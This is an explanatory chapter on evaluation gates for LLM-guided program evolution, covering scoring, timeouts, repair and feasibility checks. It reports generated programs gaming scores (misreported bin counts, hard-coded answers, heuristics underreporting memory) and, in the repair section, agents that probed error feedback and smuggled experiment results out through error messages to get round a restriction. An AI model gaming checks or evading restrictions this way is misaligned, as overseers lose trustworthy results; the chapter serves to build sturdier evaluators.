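At the end, the harness returns one combined score, the separate measurements behind it and a text log. AlphaEvolve tries to maximise the combined score, and Google Cloud advises customers to calculate that score with ordinary code rather than a language model. The evaluator in *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* similarly returns five measurements, but only the Rand index, which measures how well two groupings agree, affects which programs survive.

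Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* describes the last step, in which the program enters the database. An evaluator first locks the program so that no other evaluator tests it at the same time. The evaluator must then submit the scores with the matching lock code. The program joins AlphaEvolve's pool of potential parents only after the evaluator has done this.

### Five faulty bin-packing programs

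An example shows how much depends on the scoring code. Suppose each candidate packs a whole list and returns the packing and the number of bins. The gate follows FunSearch's pseudocode, but the user has written careless scoring code. It uses the negative of the bin count that the candidate reports, so fewer bins give a higher score. Each bin holds 10, and the two test lists are the earlier 4, 6, 5, 3, 7, 5 and a shorter one, 7, 4, 5.

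The gate receives five faulty programs:

- The crashing program is a version of best fit that ranks bins by 1/(r − s), so it divides by zero on a perfect fit.
- The looping program never opens a second bin and keeps searching the first one for room.
- The overfilling program puts every item into one bin.
- The misreporting program packs by best fit but numbers its bins from zero and returns the last number as the total.
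- The hard-coded program returns the best packing of the first list, whatever list it receives.

The table shows the number of bins that each program reports. The mean covers only the recorded scores, as in FunSearch.

| Program | Bins reported, first list | Bins reported, second list | Mean score | What stops the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit, correct | 4 | 2 | −3 | – |
| Crashing | Error | 2 | −2 | Counting failed lists against the program |
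| Looping | Out of time | Out of time | None | The time limit |
| Overfilling | 1 | 1 | −1 | Checking the contents of each bin |
| Misreporting | 3 | 1 | −2 | Counting the bins in the evaluator |
| Hard-coded | 3 | 3 | −3 | Comparing the packed items with the list, and requiring every list to pass |

The gate stops only the looping program, after two runs of 30 seconds. The other four enter the database. Three of them rank above the correct version of best fit, and the hard-coded program ties with it.

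**The crashing program** fails on the first list when the item of size 6 meets a bin with exactly 6 left. The second list has no perfect fit, so the program runs and earns a score. A gate that required a score on every list would reject this program, but it would miss the fault if neither list had a perfect fit. Whether the program crashes also depends on how the evaluator passes the data. Division by zero stops the program if the data are ordinary Python numbers, but with a NumPy array it gives infinity and a warning. Infinity is the highest possible score, so the program would then choose the perfect fit and work correctly.

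**The overfilling program** gets the best score. To reject it, the scoring code must add up the contents of each bin and return an empty result if any total exceeds 10. It must also check that every item appears exactly once, since a program could otherwise save bins by leaving items out. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) found this second gap in a benchmark for ordering database transactions, whose validity check never tested whether a schedule included every transaction. The top-scoring program scheduled only one of the 100 transactions in each workload and got about four times the best earlier score.

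A fixed skeleton can make some of these faults impossible. In FunSearch's cap-set program, the code around the model's function gives every forbidden point a priority of minus infinity, so the function cannot select one. A bin-packing skeleton can pass the function only the bins that the item fits in. Similarly, in the planner that Gestrin and Seipp used, the model's heuristic only guides the search, and the planner ensures that any plan it returns is valid.

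**The misreporting program** would pass a feasibility check, because its packing is correct and only the reported total is wrong. A lower bound would catch the reported total of 1 on the second list, since items with a total size of 16 cannot fit into one bin of 10. It would not catch the reported total of 3 on the first list, because 3 is the optimum there. The evaluator can fix this by counting the bins itself. It then gets 4 and 2, the same as for best fit, and the gate can keep a sound heuristic with the right score.

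In *Vulcan* (2025), a model wrote fifty heuristics for deciding what a cache should discard, and each had to report how much extra memory it used per stored object. Manual inspection showed that all fifty underreported this amount. They therefore exceeded their memory budget, yet the evaluator credited the search with an improvement of 3% to 5.1% over a simple rule that discards the oldest object first. Heuristics with memory-safety bugs also passed. Correcting such a report is harder than counting bins, because the evaluator has to measure memory while the program runs. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) lists a similar gap in a data-broadcasting task, where the scorer accepts a program that misstates its own price.

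**The hard-coded program**, when run on the second list, returns items that are not in that list. Checking the items would mark this run invalid, but FunSearch would still store the program because it succeeded on the first list. The gate therefore also has to require a valid answer on every list.

A small change would get the hard-coded program past even that rule. Suppose it returns the stored packing for the first list and uses best fit for every other list. Its answers are then valid on both lists and use 3 and 2 bins, for a mean score of −2.5, which beats best fit. Checking these two answers cannot reveal the hard-coding. On new lists the program would do no better than best fit, which is why developers keep held-out instances that the search never uses.

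Romera-Paredes and colleagues took a related precaution in one bin-packing experiment. They developed heuristics on lists of 5,000 items, tested them on lists of 10,000, and excluded any function that explicitly used the number of bins. Such a function might work at one list length and fail at another.

### Discarding or repairing failed programs

The simplest way to handle a failed program is to discard it. This suited FunSearch, which generated so many programs that it could lose some nearly correct ones without much harm. There is more reason to salvage such programs when a system makes only a few dozen requests.

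A repair loop sends the failed program back to the model with the error message. LLaMEA, the system from van Stein and Bäck, does this within its normal search. AutoModSAT, which Sun, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe in *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models*, uses separate agents to write code, evaluate it and repair it if it fails. The system rewrites parts of a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. A repair took about 20 seconds on average, nearly as long as the 21 or so needed to write a new candidate.

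Gestrin and Seipp published detailed figures on repair in May 2026. Three models (GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.6 and MiMo-v2.5-pro) wrote heuristics in C++ for the Scorpion planner. Little public code uses Scorpion's interface for heuristics, so even strong models often used it incorrectly. The gate compiled each heuristic and called it on a minimal problem. If either step failed, the system sent the error message to a model chosen at random from the repair pool, up to four times.

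Gestrin and Seipp report that 79.1% of the heuristics worked the first time, another 13.3% worked after one repair, and 2.5% still failed after four repairs. Their published counts give 79.0% instead of 79.1%, and 2.4% instead of 2.5%. The counts can also be used to calculate how often each repair succeeded.

| Attempt | Programs tried | Programs that worked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 5,011 | 3,961 | 79.0% |
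| First repair | 1,050 | 667 | 63.5% |
| Second repair | 383 | 166 | 43.3% |
| Third repair | 217 | 64 | 29.5% |
| Fourth repair | 153 | 32 | 20.9% |

Each repair was less likely to succeed than the one before, presumably because the easy errors were already gone. If a repair uses as many resources as a new program, as it roughly did in AutoModSAT, a new request was the better way to get a working program at every stage. Repair can still be worthwhile when the failed program contains a good idea that a new request might not produce. It is also more useful when first attempts usually fail, as they did for several of the models that Liang and colleagues tested.

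Heuristics needed repair less often when the models reasoned more. The share that worked the first time rose from 73.0% with no reasoning to 83.4% at medium effort, but the quality of the working heuristics barely changed. These percentages exclude replies that contained no usable program. At low effort, about 10% of requests ran out of time while the model was still reasoning. An earlier run with a tight limit on output length lost about 59% of its 320 iterations in a similar way, yet it produced the heuristic with the highest training score of all.

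"Worked" here means only that a heuristic compiled and ran on one minimal problem. Some of these heuristics then scored zero on the real training tasks. A repair can also remove an error message without fixing the fault. For example, a model might repair the crashing bin-packing program by making it skip every bin where r equals s. The repaired program never divides by zero, but it also never fills a bin exactly, so it puts items of 4 and 6 into separate bins. The gate then has to detect a poor heuristic instead of a clear error.

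The error message needs some care because it carries information out of the sandbox. The evaluator in *Evolving Executable Pipeline Programs for AutoML with Language Models* returns only the first error and the line that caused it. In the heuristic-design runs of AgenticEvolve, Peng and colleagues returned the full traceback, which lists the function calls that led to the error. In 120 of 131 failed evaluations, the error message revealed the location of the evaluator's file. An audit found no program that used this information or read files outside its own temporary directory.

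The same audit found that agents had deliberately used failures in two runs of the AgenticEvolve version in which they were not supposed to run their own experiments. In one run, an agent first tested whether it would receive the text of an error message. It then submitted a program that, while loading, simulated about 150 packing rules on made-up lists and returned the rankings in an error message. The agents got around the restriction on experiments but obtained no data about the hidden test lists.

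Google Cloud's two guides differ on how AlphaEvolve uses error logs. According to the guide to implementation patterns, the search does not use the logs as a signal, but they help people analyse failures afterwards. According to the architecture guide, the logs go into later prompts so that the model can learn from its errors. Both may be true if the logs affect the prompts but not the scores.

### Partial credit and penalties

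A gate can also keep a failed program and give it a bad score. Google Cloud recommends partial credit for programs that pass some of the functional tests. A program that passes four of five tests should get 0.8 rather than an empty score, because AlphaEvolve ignores programs with empty scores. The crashing bin-packing program would get 0.8 on five short lists if only one of them had a perfect fit. The search could then build on it, whereas a gate that discarded every failure would discard it along with programs that fail all five tests.

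Partial scores for invalid programs matter most when valid programs are rare, as in HeuriGym's wire-planning problem, which none of the models solved. A score based on the number of overloaded regions could show which programs came closest to a valid solution.

A penalty that is too small makes it profitable to break the rules. Suppose that the score for a packing is

score = −B − λV,

where B is the number of bins, V is the total amount by which the bins are overfull, and λ is the penalty per unit. On the list 4, 6, 5, 3, 7, 5, best fit uses four bins and scores −4. A program that puts the last 5 into the bin with 5 and 3 uses three bins but overfills one by 3, so it scores −3 − 3λ. With λ = 0.2 this is −3.6, and the infeasible packing wins. With λ = 1 it is −6, and best fit wins.

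For bin packing with whole-number sizes, a penalty weight λ greater than 1 guarantees that the highest possible score belongs to a feasible packing. Suppose a packing uses B bins and is overfull by V in total, so it scores −B − λV. Removing an item from an overfull bin reduces the excess by at least 1, so moving at most V items into new bins of their own makes the packing feasible. The new packing has at most B + V bins and scores at least −B − V, which is higher than −B − λV when λ is greater than 1. If λ is below 1, an infeasible packing can score highest. For example, with items of sizes 8 and 3 and bins of capacity 10, one overfull bin scores −1 − λ, while two feasible bins score −2.

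Even with a safe penalty, the highest-scoring program found so far may be infeasible. With λ = 1.1, a program that packs the six items as 4 and 7, 6 and 5, and 5 and 3 has an excess of 2 and scores −5.2. A feasible program that gives every item its own bin scores −6. Preferring the first program during the search may be sensible, since its packing is closer to a good one. But if the search stopped there, the user would receive an infeasible program.

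Penalties based on the share of tests passed carry the same risk. Suppose a harness adds this share to a measure of speed. A correct program with a speed of 1.0 scores 2.0, while one that fails one test in five but has a speed of 1.3 scores 2.1. The harness that Google Cloud describes avoids trading correctness for speed because it runs performance tests only on programs that pass verification.

Google Cloud also suggests penalties of −10,000 or −100,000 to prevent reward hacking, in which a program scores well without solving the problem. A flat penalty gives every infeasible program the same score, so the benefit of partial credit is lost. One way to keep both the large penalty and partial credit is to score feasible packings as −B and infeasible ones as −10,000 − V. Every infeasible program then ranks below every feasible one, and infeasible programs with a smaller excess rank above those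 with a larger excess.

How much such a ranking helps depends on how the system chooses parents. FunSearch groups programs with identical scores and picks a group with probability proportional to e^(s/T), where s is the group's score and T starts at 0.1. At that starting value, a group that scores 1 point higher is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to be picked. With a penalty of 10,000, the ranking would help only until the first feasible program appeared, because FunSearch would practically never choose an infeasible one after that.

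The records should also distinguish programs that fail the basic checks from those that run properly but perform badly. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* labels the first group "invalid output" and the second "low quality". If both are recorded only as low scores, a developer cannot tell whether the model has stopped producing better heuristics or keeps making the same coding error. Whatever penalties the search uses, the final selection should reject every program that returned an infeasible answer.

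## Time limits and slow programs

An evaluation gate has to stop programs that would otherwise run forever, but it cannot reliably identify them by reading their code. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a tester existed, a programmer could use it to write a program D that takes the text of any program and checks whether that program stops when given its own text. D would then run forever if that program stops, and stop if it doesn't. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it did not stop, so the tester cannot exist.

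Partial tests are still possible. For example, a compiler can flag some loops that have no exit. But even a perfect test would be of little use to a gate, because it would pass a program that stops after a thousand years. The earlier program that drew random packings for thirty bins would almost certainly stop eventually. A gate therefore runs the program and checks only whether it returns an answer within a set time.

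### Three ways to run out of time

Timeouts can have different causes, which the evaluator does not distinguish. Rerunning the program with a shorter list or a longer time limit often helps to identify the cause.

| Fault | Example from bin packing | On a shorter list | With a longer limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program never ends | It keeps searching a full bin for room | Usually still runs out of time | Still runs out of time |
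| The program scales badly | It tries every way of grouping the items | Finishes | Finishes on slightly longer lists |
| The program never checks the time | It makes ten million random changes to a packing, however long they take | May finish | Finishes once the limit is long enough |

The last fault is common to many metaheuristics, because methods such as simulated annealing have no natural end and the programmer has to decide when to stop. *HeuriGym* states the time limit and the number of processor cores in the prompt, so the model can write a loop that checks the elapsed time. A program without such a loop may have an excellent packing in memory when the evaluator kills it, and still get no credit.

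### Limits in use

The table compares four limits. FF, the yardstick in the planning study by Gestrin and Seipp, is a strong planning heuristic written by people.

| System | Limit | What finishing in time shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | 30 seconds per input by default | The program is fast enough on the training inputs | Its speed on larger inputs |
| *HeuriGym* | 10, 60 or 300 seconds, depending on the problem | The program is fast enough on large instances | Whether more time would give a better answer |
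| Gestrin and Seipp | 30 seconds per task, or 1.3 times FF's time if that is longer | On harder tasks, the heuristic is not much slower than FF | Its speed on tasks outside the training set |
| Willemsen and colleagues | 5 minutes for the whole test of a candidate | The search procedure itself does not need much computing | How long tuning takes on a real machine |

The candidates in the last row, from Willemsen and colleagues, tune the settings of programs that run on graphics processors. Normally, the program has to be compiled and timed for each setting. The researchers had measured every setting in advance, so a candidate only had to look up the results, and a test took seconds or minutes instead of hours or days. Most candidates finished well within the limit.

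The practical time limit depends on the number of candidates. A million candidates running for 30 seconds each on a single input would occupy one processor for almost a year, and at five minutes each they would occupy it for nine and a half years. Willemsen and colleagues made only 4,000 requests to the model, so their candidates would have taken about two weeks in total even if each had used its full five minutes.

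A time limit does not control memory use. Gestrin and Seipp tested one fast evolved heuristic on 720 new tasks, with 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory for each. The planner ran out of time on only 7 tasks but ran out of memory during the search on 358.

### Programs that pass on small instances

The running time of a cubic-time program grows with the cube of the input size, so a program that takes 1 second on 100 items needs about 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes, on 1,000 items. A gate that tests programs only on lists of 100 items would let it through. In HeuriGym, the feedback instances are at least ten times smaller than those in the final evaluation, so a model can receive good feedback on a program that later runs out of time.

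The next table shows four programs that all take 1 second on 100 items.

| Growth in running time | 200 items | 1,000 items | Longest list within 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 seconds | 10 seconds | 3,000 items |
| Quadratic | 4 seconds | 100 seconds | 547 items |
| Cubic | 8 seconds | 1,000 seconds | 310 items |
| Doubles with each extra item | 4 × 10²² years | Far longer still | 104 items |

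Raising the limit is a weak remedy for bad scaling. With 300 seconds instead of 30, the cubic program could handle 669 items instead of 310, and the exponential one 108 instead of 104.

Timing a program at two sizes gives an estimate of its growth. If the time is roughly proportional to nᵏ, where n is the number of items, then

k ≈ log(t₂/t₁) / log(n₂/n₁),

where t₁ and t₂ are the times on lists of n₁ and n₂ items. A program that takes 0.125 seconds on 50 items and 1 second on 100 has k = 3. The estimate can mislead when both lists are short. Suppose that a program needs 0.9 seconds to start and another 0.1 seconds of cubic-time work on 100 items. It takes about 0.91 seconds on 50 items and 1 second on 100, so its running time seems almost constant. On 1,000 items it takes about 101 seconds.

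In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had three models write programs for the 100 combinatorial problems in their benchmark, CP-SynC-XL. To pass the automatic checks, each program had to produce output in the right format on a small instance, then finish a larger, harder one within 30 seconds. If it failed either check, the model could revise it up to four times. If no version passed the second check, the researchers kept the latest one.

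In the final evaluation, the programs had 256 seconds per instance and still returned no usable output on 18% to 68% of the instances, depending on the model, the programming method and the prompt. Nearly all of these failures were timeouts. The researchers had already excluded any instances that their reference solver could not handle in that time.

The revisions did little to make working programs faster. On instances that both the first working version and the final version solved correctly, the median speed-up was between 0.99 and 1.03. The revisions helped mainly by fixing programs that had crashed or returned output in the wrong format.

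More capable models may use slow methods more often. In *Large Language Model for Discrete Optimization Problems*, Qian, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested generated code on 13 kinds of problem with a limit of 300 seconds. They report that code from the stronger models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, timed out more often, and suggest that one cause may be dynamic programming, an exact method that can become very slow on large instances. The evidence is weak because the models are old and the weaker ones often failed to produce a program that ran. In addition, the printed formula for the timeout rate counts runs that finished in time, which is the opposite of what the discussion describes.

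### Two-stage timing in vehicle routing

A gate can save time by giving every candidate a short run and only the promising ones a longer run. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Revisiting Learning to Delegate* for a delivery problem in which vehicles of limited capacity must serve every customer over the shortest total distance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote programs that chose groups of existing routes, and a fixed solver then tried to improve each group. Each program's score was the average percentage reduction from the starting distance over 90 instances with 500 customers each.

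Each candidate went through three steps:

1. **Quick checks.** The gate checked the syntax and the permitted Python features, then tested whether the program returned valid groups of routes on sample data. These checks shared a limit of five seconds.
2. **Screen.** The program ran for 60 seconds on each instance. It advanced if its score was no more than 0.05 percentage points below the 60-second score of the best program so far.
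3. **Full run.** The program started again from the original routes, with 120 seconds per instance and a different random seed for the solver. It became the new best program if it beat the old one's 120-second score by at least 0.05 points.

The model made 157 proposals, of which 149 completed the screen and 65 completed the full run. If every run used all its time, a screen took 1.5 processor-hours and a full run took 3, for a total of about 419 processor-hours. Giving all 149 programs a full run without screening would have taken 447, so the screen saved only about 6%. A screen uses half as much processor time as a full run, so screening saves time only if fewer than half of the candidates advance, and here 44% did.

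Continuing the first run for another 60 seconds would have used less processor time, about 321 processor-hours. But a program that did well by chance in the first minute would have kept that advantage, whereas the fresh run with a new seed tests the program again without it.

A short screen can wrongly reject a program that starts slowly and improves later. Program 142 was 0.15 points behind after 60 seconds and was not run for the full 120 seconds, so its final score is unknown. The margin required in the last step can also exclude good programs. Program 143 improved on the best score by 0.0496 points, just short of the required 0.05. It stayed in consideration because the researchers shortlisted twelve programs by their 120-second scores and compared them again on separate instances.

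The time limit covered both the candidate program and the solver, so a program that took a long time to choose routes left less time to improve them. The evaluator stored the latest valid routes outside the candidate and accepted an improvement only if it finished checking it before the limit. If time ran out in the middle of an improvement, only that improvement was lost.

For the final tests, Wang, Liu and colleagues allowed 300 seconds for 500 customers, 600 for 1,000 and 1,200 for 2,000. The limit doubles when the number of customers doubles, which suits a program whose running time grows linearly, but a cubic-time program would need eight times as long.

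### Time caps written by the model

Some programs stop too early because the model wrote its own time limit into them. Wang, Song and colleagues found that models frequently did this unless they were instructed not to in the prompt. In a program that uses OR-Tools, one line of code can make the solver stop after a chosen number of seconds.

If a program stops its solver after 10 seconds when the evaluator allows 256, the evaluator may record a poor answer or none, and the result doesn't show what the solver would have found in the remaining time. A comparison of two such programs would also partly measure the time limits that the model happened to choose. Wang, Song and colleagues therefore used the prompt to ban time limits inside the programs and imposed all limits from outside them.

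A cap on the number of iterations can have the same effect. When the prompt asked for efficient search, 12 of the 99 plain Python programs from DeepSeek-V3.2 stopped after a fixed number of iterations. For five of those 12, the share of correct answers was at least five percentage points lower than for the basic prompt's program on the same problem.

The ban suited a benchmark that accepted only optimal answers to its optimisation problems. But a heuristic that could keep improving its answer indefinitely needs to stop itself. The evaluator can pass it a time budget as an input, say 10 seconds, and kill it after 12 seconds. The developer can then change the budget without changing the program, and a program that checks the time has two seconds after the budget runs out to return its best answer.

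### Errors in the clock

The same program can take longer on a busy machine. Gestrin and Seipp's experiment ran out of language model credit partway through, and later iterations moved to computers that happened to be under heavier load, which lowered the scores that depended on speed. The load was part of the reason the search seemed to stall late in the runs, when improvements became much rarer at medium reasoning effort and partly at low effort.

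Their scoring formula shows how much a delay can matter. If a heuristic solves a task in t seconds under a limit of T seconds, and t is between 1 and T, the task contributes

0.25 + 0.75 × (1 − log t / log T).

With a limit of 30 seconds, a task solved in 5 seconds contributes 0.645. If a busy machine increases the time to 6 seconds, the contribution falls to 0.605. Among the nine runs that started from FF, the highest and lowest best training scores differed by 0.043, so a 20% delay on every task could hide almost all of that difference. The system also stores old scores, so a new heuristic tested on a busy machine is at a disadvantage against heuristics scored on less busy ones.

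A small delay can make a program fail if its usual running time is close to the limit. A program that normally takes 28 seconds needs 30.8 seconds if a slower machine makes it take 10% longer, so it fails a 30-second limit. Some programs that time out can pass when rerun on a lightly loaded machine.

Averaging the times of 100 independent runs cuts the random error to a tenth of that of a single run. Willemsen and colleagues ran each search procedure 100 times on each tuning problem, mainly because the procedures make random choices. Averaging does not correct for a machine that is busy throughout, so a fair comparison also requires running the old and new programs under the same conditions, ideally in alternation.

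Running programs on fixed hardware helps keep their timings consistent. Wang, Liu and colleagues gave each run its own processor core. Wang, Song and colleagues kept each experiment on one computer and set its processors to run at full speed. But each computer could run up to 100 solver processes on 64 hardware threads, so programs may still have competed for processor time.

A limit on processor time counts only the time the processor spends on a program, so it is less sensitive to load than a limit on elapsed time. But it does not stop a program that is waiting for user input, because waiting uses almost no processor time. A gate that limits processor time also needs a limit on elapsed time.

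### Keeping slow but promising programs

A slow program may contain a good idea that a later version could run faster. Counting operations can reveal such programs. Gestrin and Seipp counted the states the planner evaluated before reaching the goal and compared this number with the count for the FF heuristic. A heuristic that guides the search well needs fewer evaluations, even if each one takes longer. Machine load does not change this count unless it causes a timeout.

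Gestrin and Seipp's system sorted heuristics into a grid by this count and by evaluations per second, and kept the best-scoring heuristic in each cell. A slow heuristic that guided the search well could therefore survive alongside a fast one that guided it less well, and both could serve as parents.

Counting operations cannot replace measuring running time, because some operations take longer than others. One of the best evolved heuristics returns the same values as FF but calculates them faster, because it stops part of the calculation once it has reached every goal and resets only the data it has used. The two heuristics would have equal evaluation counts, so the improvement shows up only in running time.

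## Checking that the answer is allowed

In a feasibility check, trusted code tests the solution that a candidate program returns against every constraint of the problem. It ignores whatever the program reports about its own answer and recalculates the objective, which corrects misreporting like that of the bin-packing program.

Circle packing is a compact example. The task is to place N circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A solution lists a centre (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a radius rᵢ for each circle. Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, gives the constraints:

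- Every radius is positive: rᵢ > 0.
- Every circle lies inside the square: rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ and rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ.
- No two circles overlap: (xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)² for every pair.

In Sander's system, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote complete packing programs, which each had 120 seconds for each value of N. A checker that shared no code with the programs then tested the constraints and added up the radii itself. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar separation for the same problem. Each program saves its solution to a file for an evaluator that the program cannot change.

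### What the check costs and what it leaves open

Checking 26 circles takes 455 tests: 26 for positive radii, 104 for the sides of the square and 325 for the pairs. Checking 114 circles takes 7,011 tests, which a computer still finishes almost instantly. Finding the best arrangement of 26 circles means choosing 78 numbers together, and most searches get stuck in arrangements that no small change improves.

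Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, recommend FunSearch mainly for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For the eight-dimensional cap-set problem, they put the number of possible combinations at roughly 10⁷⁶⁰. Any two points lie on a line with exactly one third point, so a checker can test FunSearch's set of 512 points by going through its 130,816 pairs and looking for that third point in the set, instead of testing all 22 million triples.

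A feasible solution can still be far from optimal. Packomania, a public database of the best known circle packings, listed a total of 5.163845 for 101 circles but only 5.055187 for 102. The second figure could not have been the best possible, because adding a tiny circle in a gap in the 101-circle packing would give a higher total. A feasibility check cannot detect this because it tests each packing separately. Sander's system improved the records for ten values of N by 2.4% to 5.4%, and its simple starting program had already beaten all ten before the model made any changes. The new packings are valid, but nobody has shown that they are optimal.

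The check also covers only the instance it is run on. That is enough here because the user needs the output, not the program, as with FunSearch's cap set. Sander kept the best packing for each N, even if it came from a version of the program that did worse overall.

Trusted code can contain mistakes too. One of AlphaEvolve's mathematical tasks was to find a function that makes a certain ratio small. The numerator is the largest absolute value in a list of numbers calculated from the function. Wang, Su and colleagues point out that AlphaEvolve's evaluator took the largest number in the list and then dropped any minus sign. For the list 3, −5, 2, the correct value is 5, but the evaluator would use 3. AlphaEvolve reported a ratio of 1.4557, but the same function scores substantially worse under the correct formula.

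### Rejecting bad solutions or preventing them

Sander's programs build the whole solution, and the checker accepts or rejects it. The other main design, used in FunSearch, has a fixed skeleton that never takes a forbidden step. The model's priority function determines what the skeleton tries first.

Ellenberg and colleagues explain this design with a graph problem. The task is to draw as many lines as possible between a set of points without creating a 4-cycle, a closed route along four lines through four different points. The priority function gives every possible line a number. The skeleton, a function called `solve`, starts with no lines drawn and goes through the possible lines from highest priority to lowest, adding each one unless it would complete a 4-cycle.

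Suppose there are five points, A to E. One priority function ranks the lines between them alphabetically: AB, AC, AD, AE, BC and so on. Another puts the sides of the pentagon ABCDE first: AB, BC, CD, DE and EA. The table shows the result for this skeleton and for a variant that stops at the first line it must reject.

| Priority function | Skeleton skips forbidden lines | Skeleton stops at the first forbidden line |
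|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical | 6 lines: AB, AC, AD, AE, BC, DE | 5 lines: AB, AC, AD, AE, BC |
| Pentagon first | 5 lines: AB, BC, CD, DE, EA | 5 lines: AB, BC, CD, DE, EA |

All four drawings are feasible, as is the result of any other ranking. Five points allow at most six lines. The pentagon can't go beyond five because any further line would divide it into a triangle and a 4-cycle. The alphabetical function is better with the first skeleton but not with the second. More generally, Ellenberg and colleagues point out that a priority function is good or bad only in combination with a particular `solve`.

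A solution that is feasible by construction can be almost useless. Another of their problems asks for a long list of whole numbers between 0 and n such that, for every prime p, at least one remainder on division by p never occurs in the list. The skeleton starts with all the numbers. For each prime up to n, the model's function returns a remainder, and the skeleton removes every number that has that remainder when divided by the prime. The starting function always returns 1, which leaves only 0 and 2, because every other number has a remainder of 1 for some prime. This list is valid, but the best known list for n = 5,000 has 672 numbers.

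Skeletons suit problems in which a legal next step always exists. In bin packing, the skeleton can always open another bin. In a delivery problem with a fixed number of vehicles and strict time windows, it may be left with a customer that no vehicle can serve in time, and then it has to backtrack or give up. A priority function can also crash or run too long, so the gate still needs its other checks. A skeleton also limits what the search can find, because the model cannot change how the solution is built.

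### Prewritten checks in 3D packing

A third option is to give the program trusted constraint code that it can call while building a solution. Quan, Sun and López-Ibáñez (2025), in *Re-evaluating LLM-based Heuristic Search*, tried this on packing boxes into as few containers as possible. They used Evolution of Heuristics with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had to write code that chose each box and its container, position and orientation.

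The basic constraints are that boxes stay inside their container and do not overlap. Harder versions of the problem keep certain types of box apart and require support from below. A box that does not stand on the floor must satisfy

α × l × w ≤ total area in contact with the boxes beneath it,

where l and w are the length and width of its base and α is the share that needs support. A base of 40 by 30 cm has an area of 1,200 cm². If 600 cm² rests on one box and 500 cm² on another, the support is 92%. The box passes with α = 0.9 but fails with α = 1, the value that Quan and colleagues used.

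The researchers first asked for 20 programs without any help. They then asked for another 20, this time supplying tested code for overlaps, stability and separation, and put the failures through three rounds of repair. In each round, they gave the model the error message, a list of broken constraints or a notice that time had run out.

| Method | Valid programs | Timed out | Crashed or broke a constraint |
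|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Prewritten constraint code | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| After one repair | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| After two repairs | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| After three repairs | 17 | 3 | 0 |

Of the 16 faulty programs in the first row, nine crashed, often because they did not set a variable on every path through the code. The other seven returned impossible packings or left out part of the answer. An evolutionary search needs a population of working programs to start from, and the two programs that worked were too few.

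The prewritten code removed most of these faults, but timeouts rose from two to ten, probably because fewer programs crashed early, as with EvoCoCo. Repair then fixed most of the timeouts. Quan and colleagues did not try repair without the prewritten code, so it is unclear whether repair alone would have been enough. The samples are also small, and a 2026 model would probably fail less often.

Prewritten checks guarantee less than a skeleton does, because a program can fail to call them or misuse the result. The evaluator still has to check the finished packing.

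Feasible packings were also easier to obtain than good ones. Over all 47 instances of the basic problem, the best generated heuristic used 763 containers, compared with 762 for a human-designed greedy method and 689 for an exact solver. Quan and colleagues then put the model's scoring function into a stronger human-designed search method, which reduced the average to 694.3, 0.8% above the exact solver. When both support and separation were required, the gap grew to 3.6% (746 containers against 720). The generated heuristics handled the extra constraints by filtering out forbidden placements, which keeps every step legal but does not favour arrangements that leave good options for later boxes.

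### How much error to allow

Computers store most decimal fractions inexactly. In ordinary computer arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, so a box that fits exactly may seem to stick out of its container by a tiny amount. To avoid rejecting such solutions, many checkers accept violations up to a small limit, called the tolerance.

Allowing a small error slightly changes the problem, which matters when records differ only in later decimal places. In the standard test case, packing 26 circles, OpenEvolve's checker allows an error of 10⁻⁶ and AlphaEvolve's allows none. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, used OpenEvolve's checker for their main run and later tested the solution with AlphaEvolve's. The solution passed after they reduced every radius by 10⁻⁸.

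| Solution | Tolerance of the checker | Sum of the radii |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 0 | 2.63586276 |
| ShinkaEvolve, main run | 10⁻⁶ | 2.635983099 |
| The same solution with smaller radii | 0 | 2.635982839 |
| ShinkaEvolve, separate run | 0 | 2.635977709 |

The correction reduces each of the 26 radii by 10⁻⁸, which lowers their sum by 26 × 10⁻⁸ = 2.6 × 10⁻⁷, the difference between the second and third rows. The centres do not move, so each pair of circles gains 2 × 10⁻⁸ of room and each circle gains 10⁻⁸ from the sides.

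Sources disagree about the tolerance in ShinkaEvolve's main run. Lange and colleagues give 10⁻⁶, whereas Wang, Su and colleagues give 10⁻⁷. The first figure is more reliable because it comes from the people who did the run, but the result meets either tolerance. Reducing each radius by 10⁻⁸ was enough to remove any overlap, so no two circles can have overlapped by more than 2 × 10⁻⁸.

A tolerance can decide a comparison when two scores are close enough. Shrinking every radius by 10⁻⁶ makes any solution that passes with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ exactly valid, and lowers the sum of the radii by 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. ShinkaEvolve's lead over AlphaEvolve is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, more than four times that reduction, so the tolerance cannot explain it. *ThetaEvolve* later reported a sum of 2.63598308 and listed ShinkaEvolve's as 2.63598283. This lead is only 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, and ShinkaEvolve's figure before the correction,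 2.63598310, would reverse the order. When the lead is this small, the ranking is meaningful only if both solutions have passed the same check.

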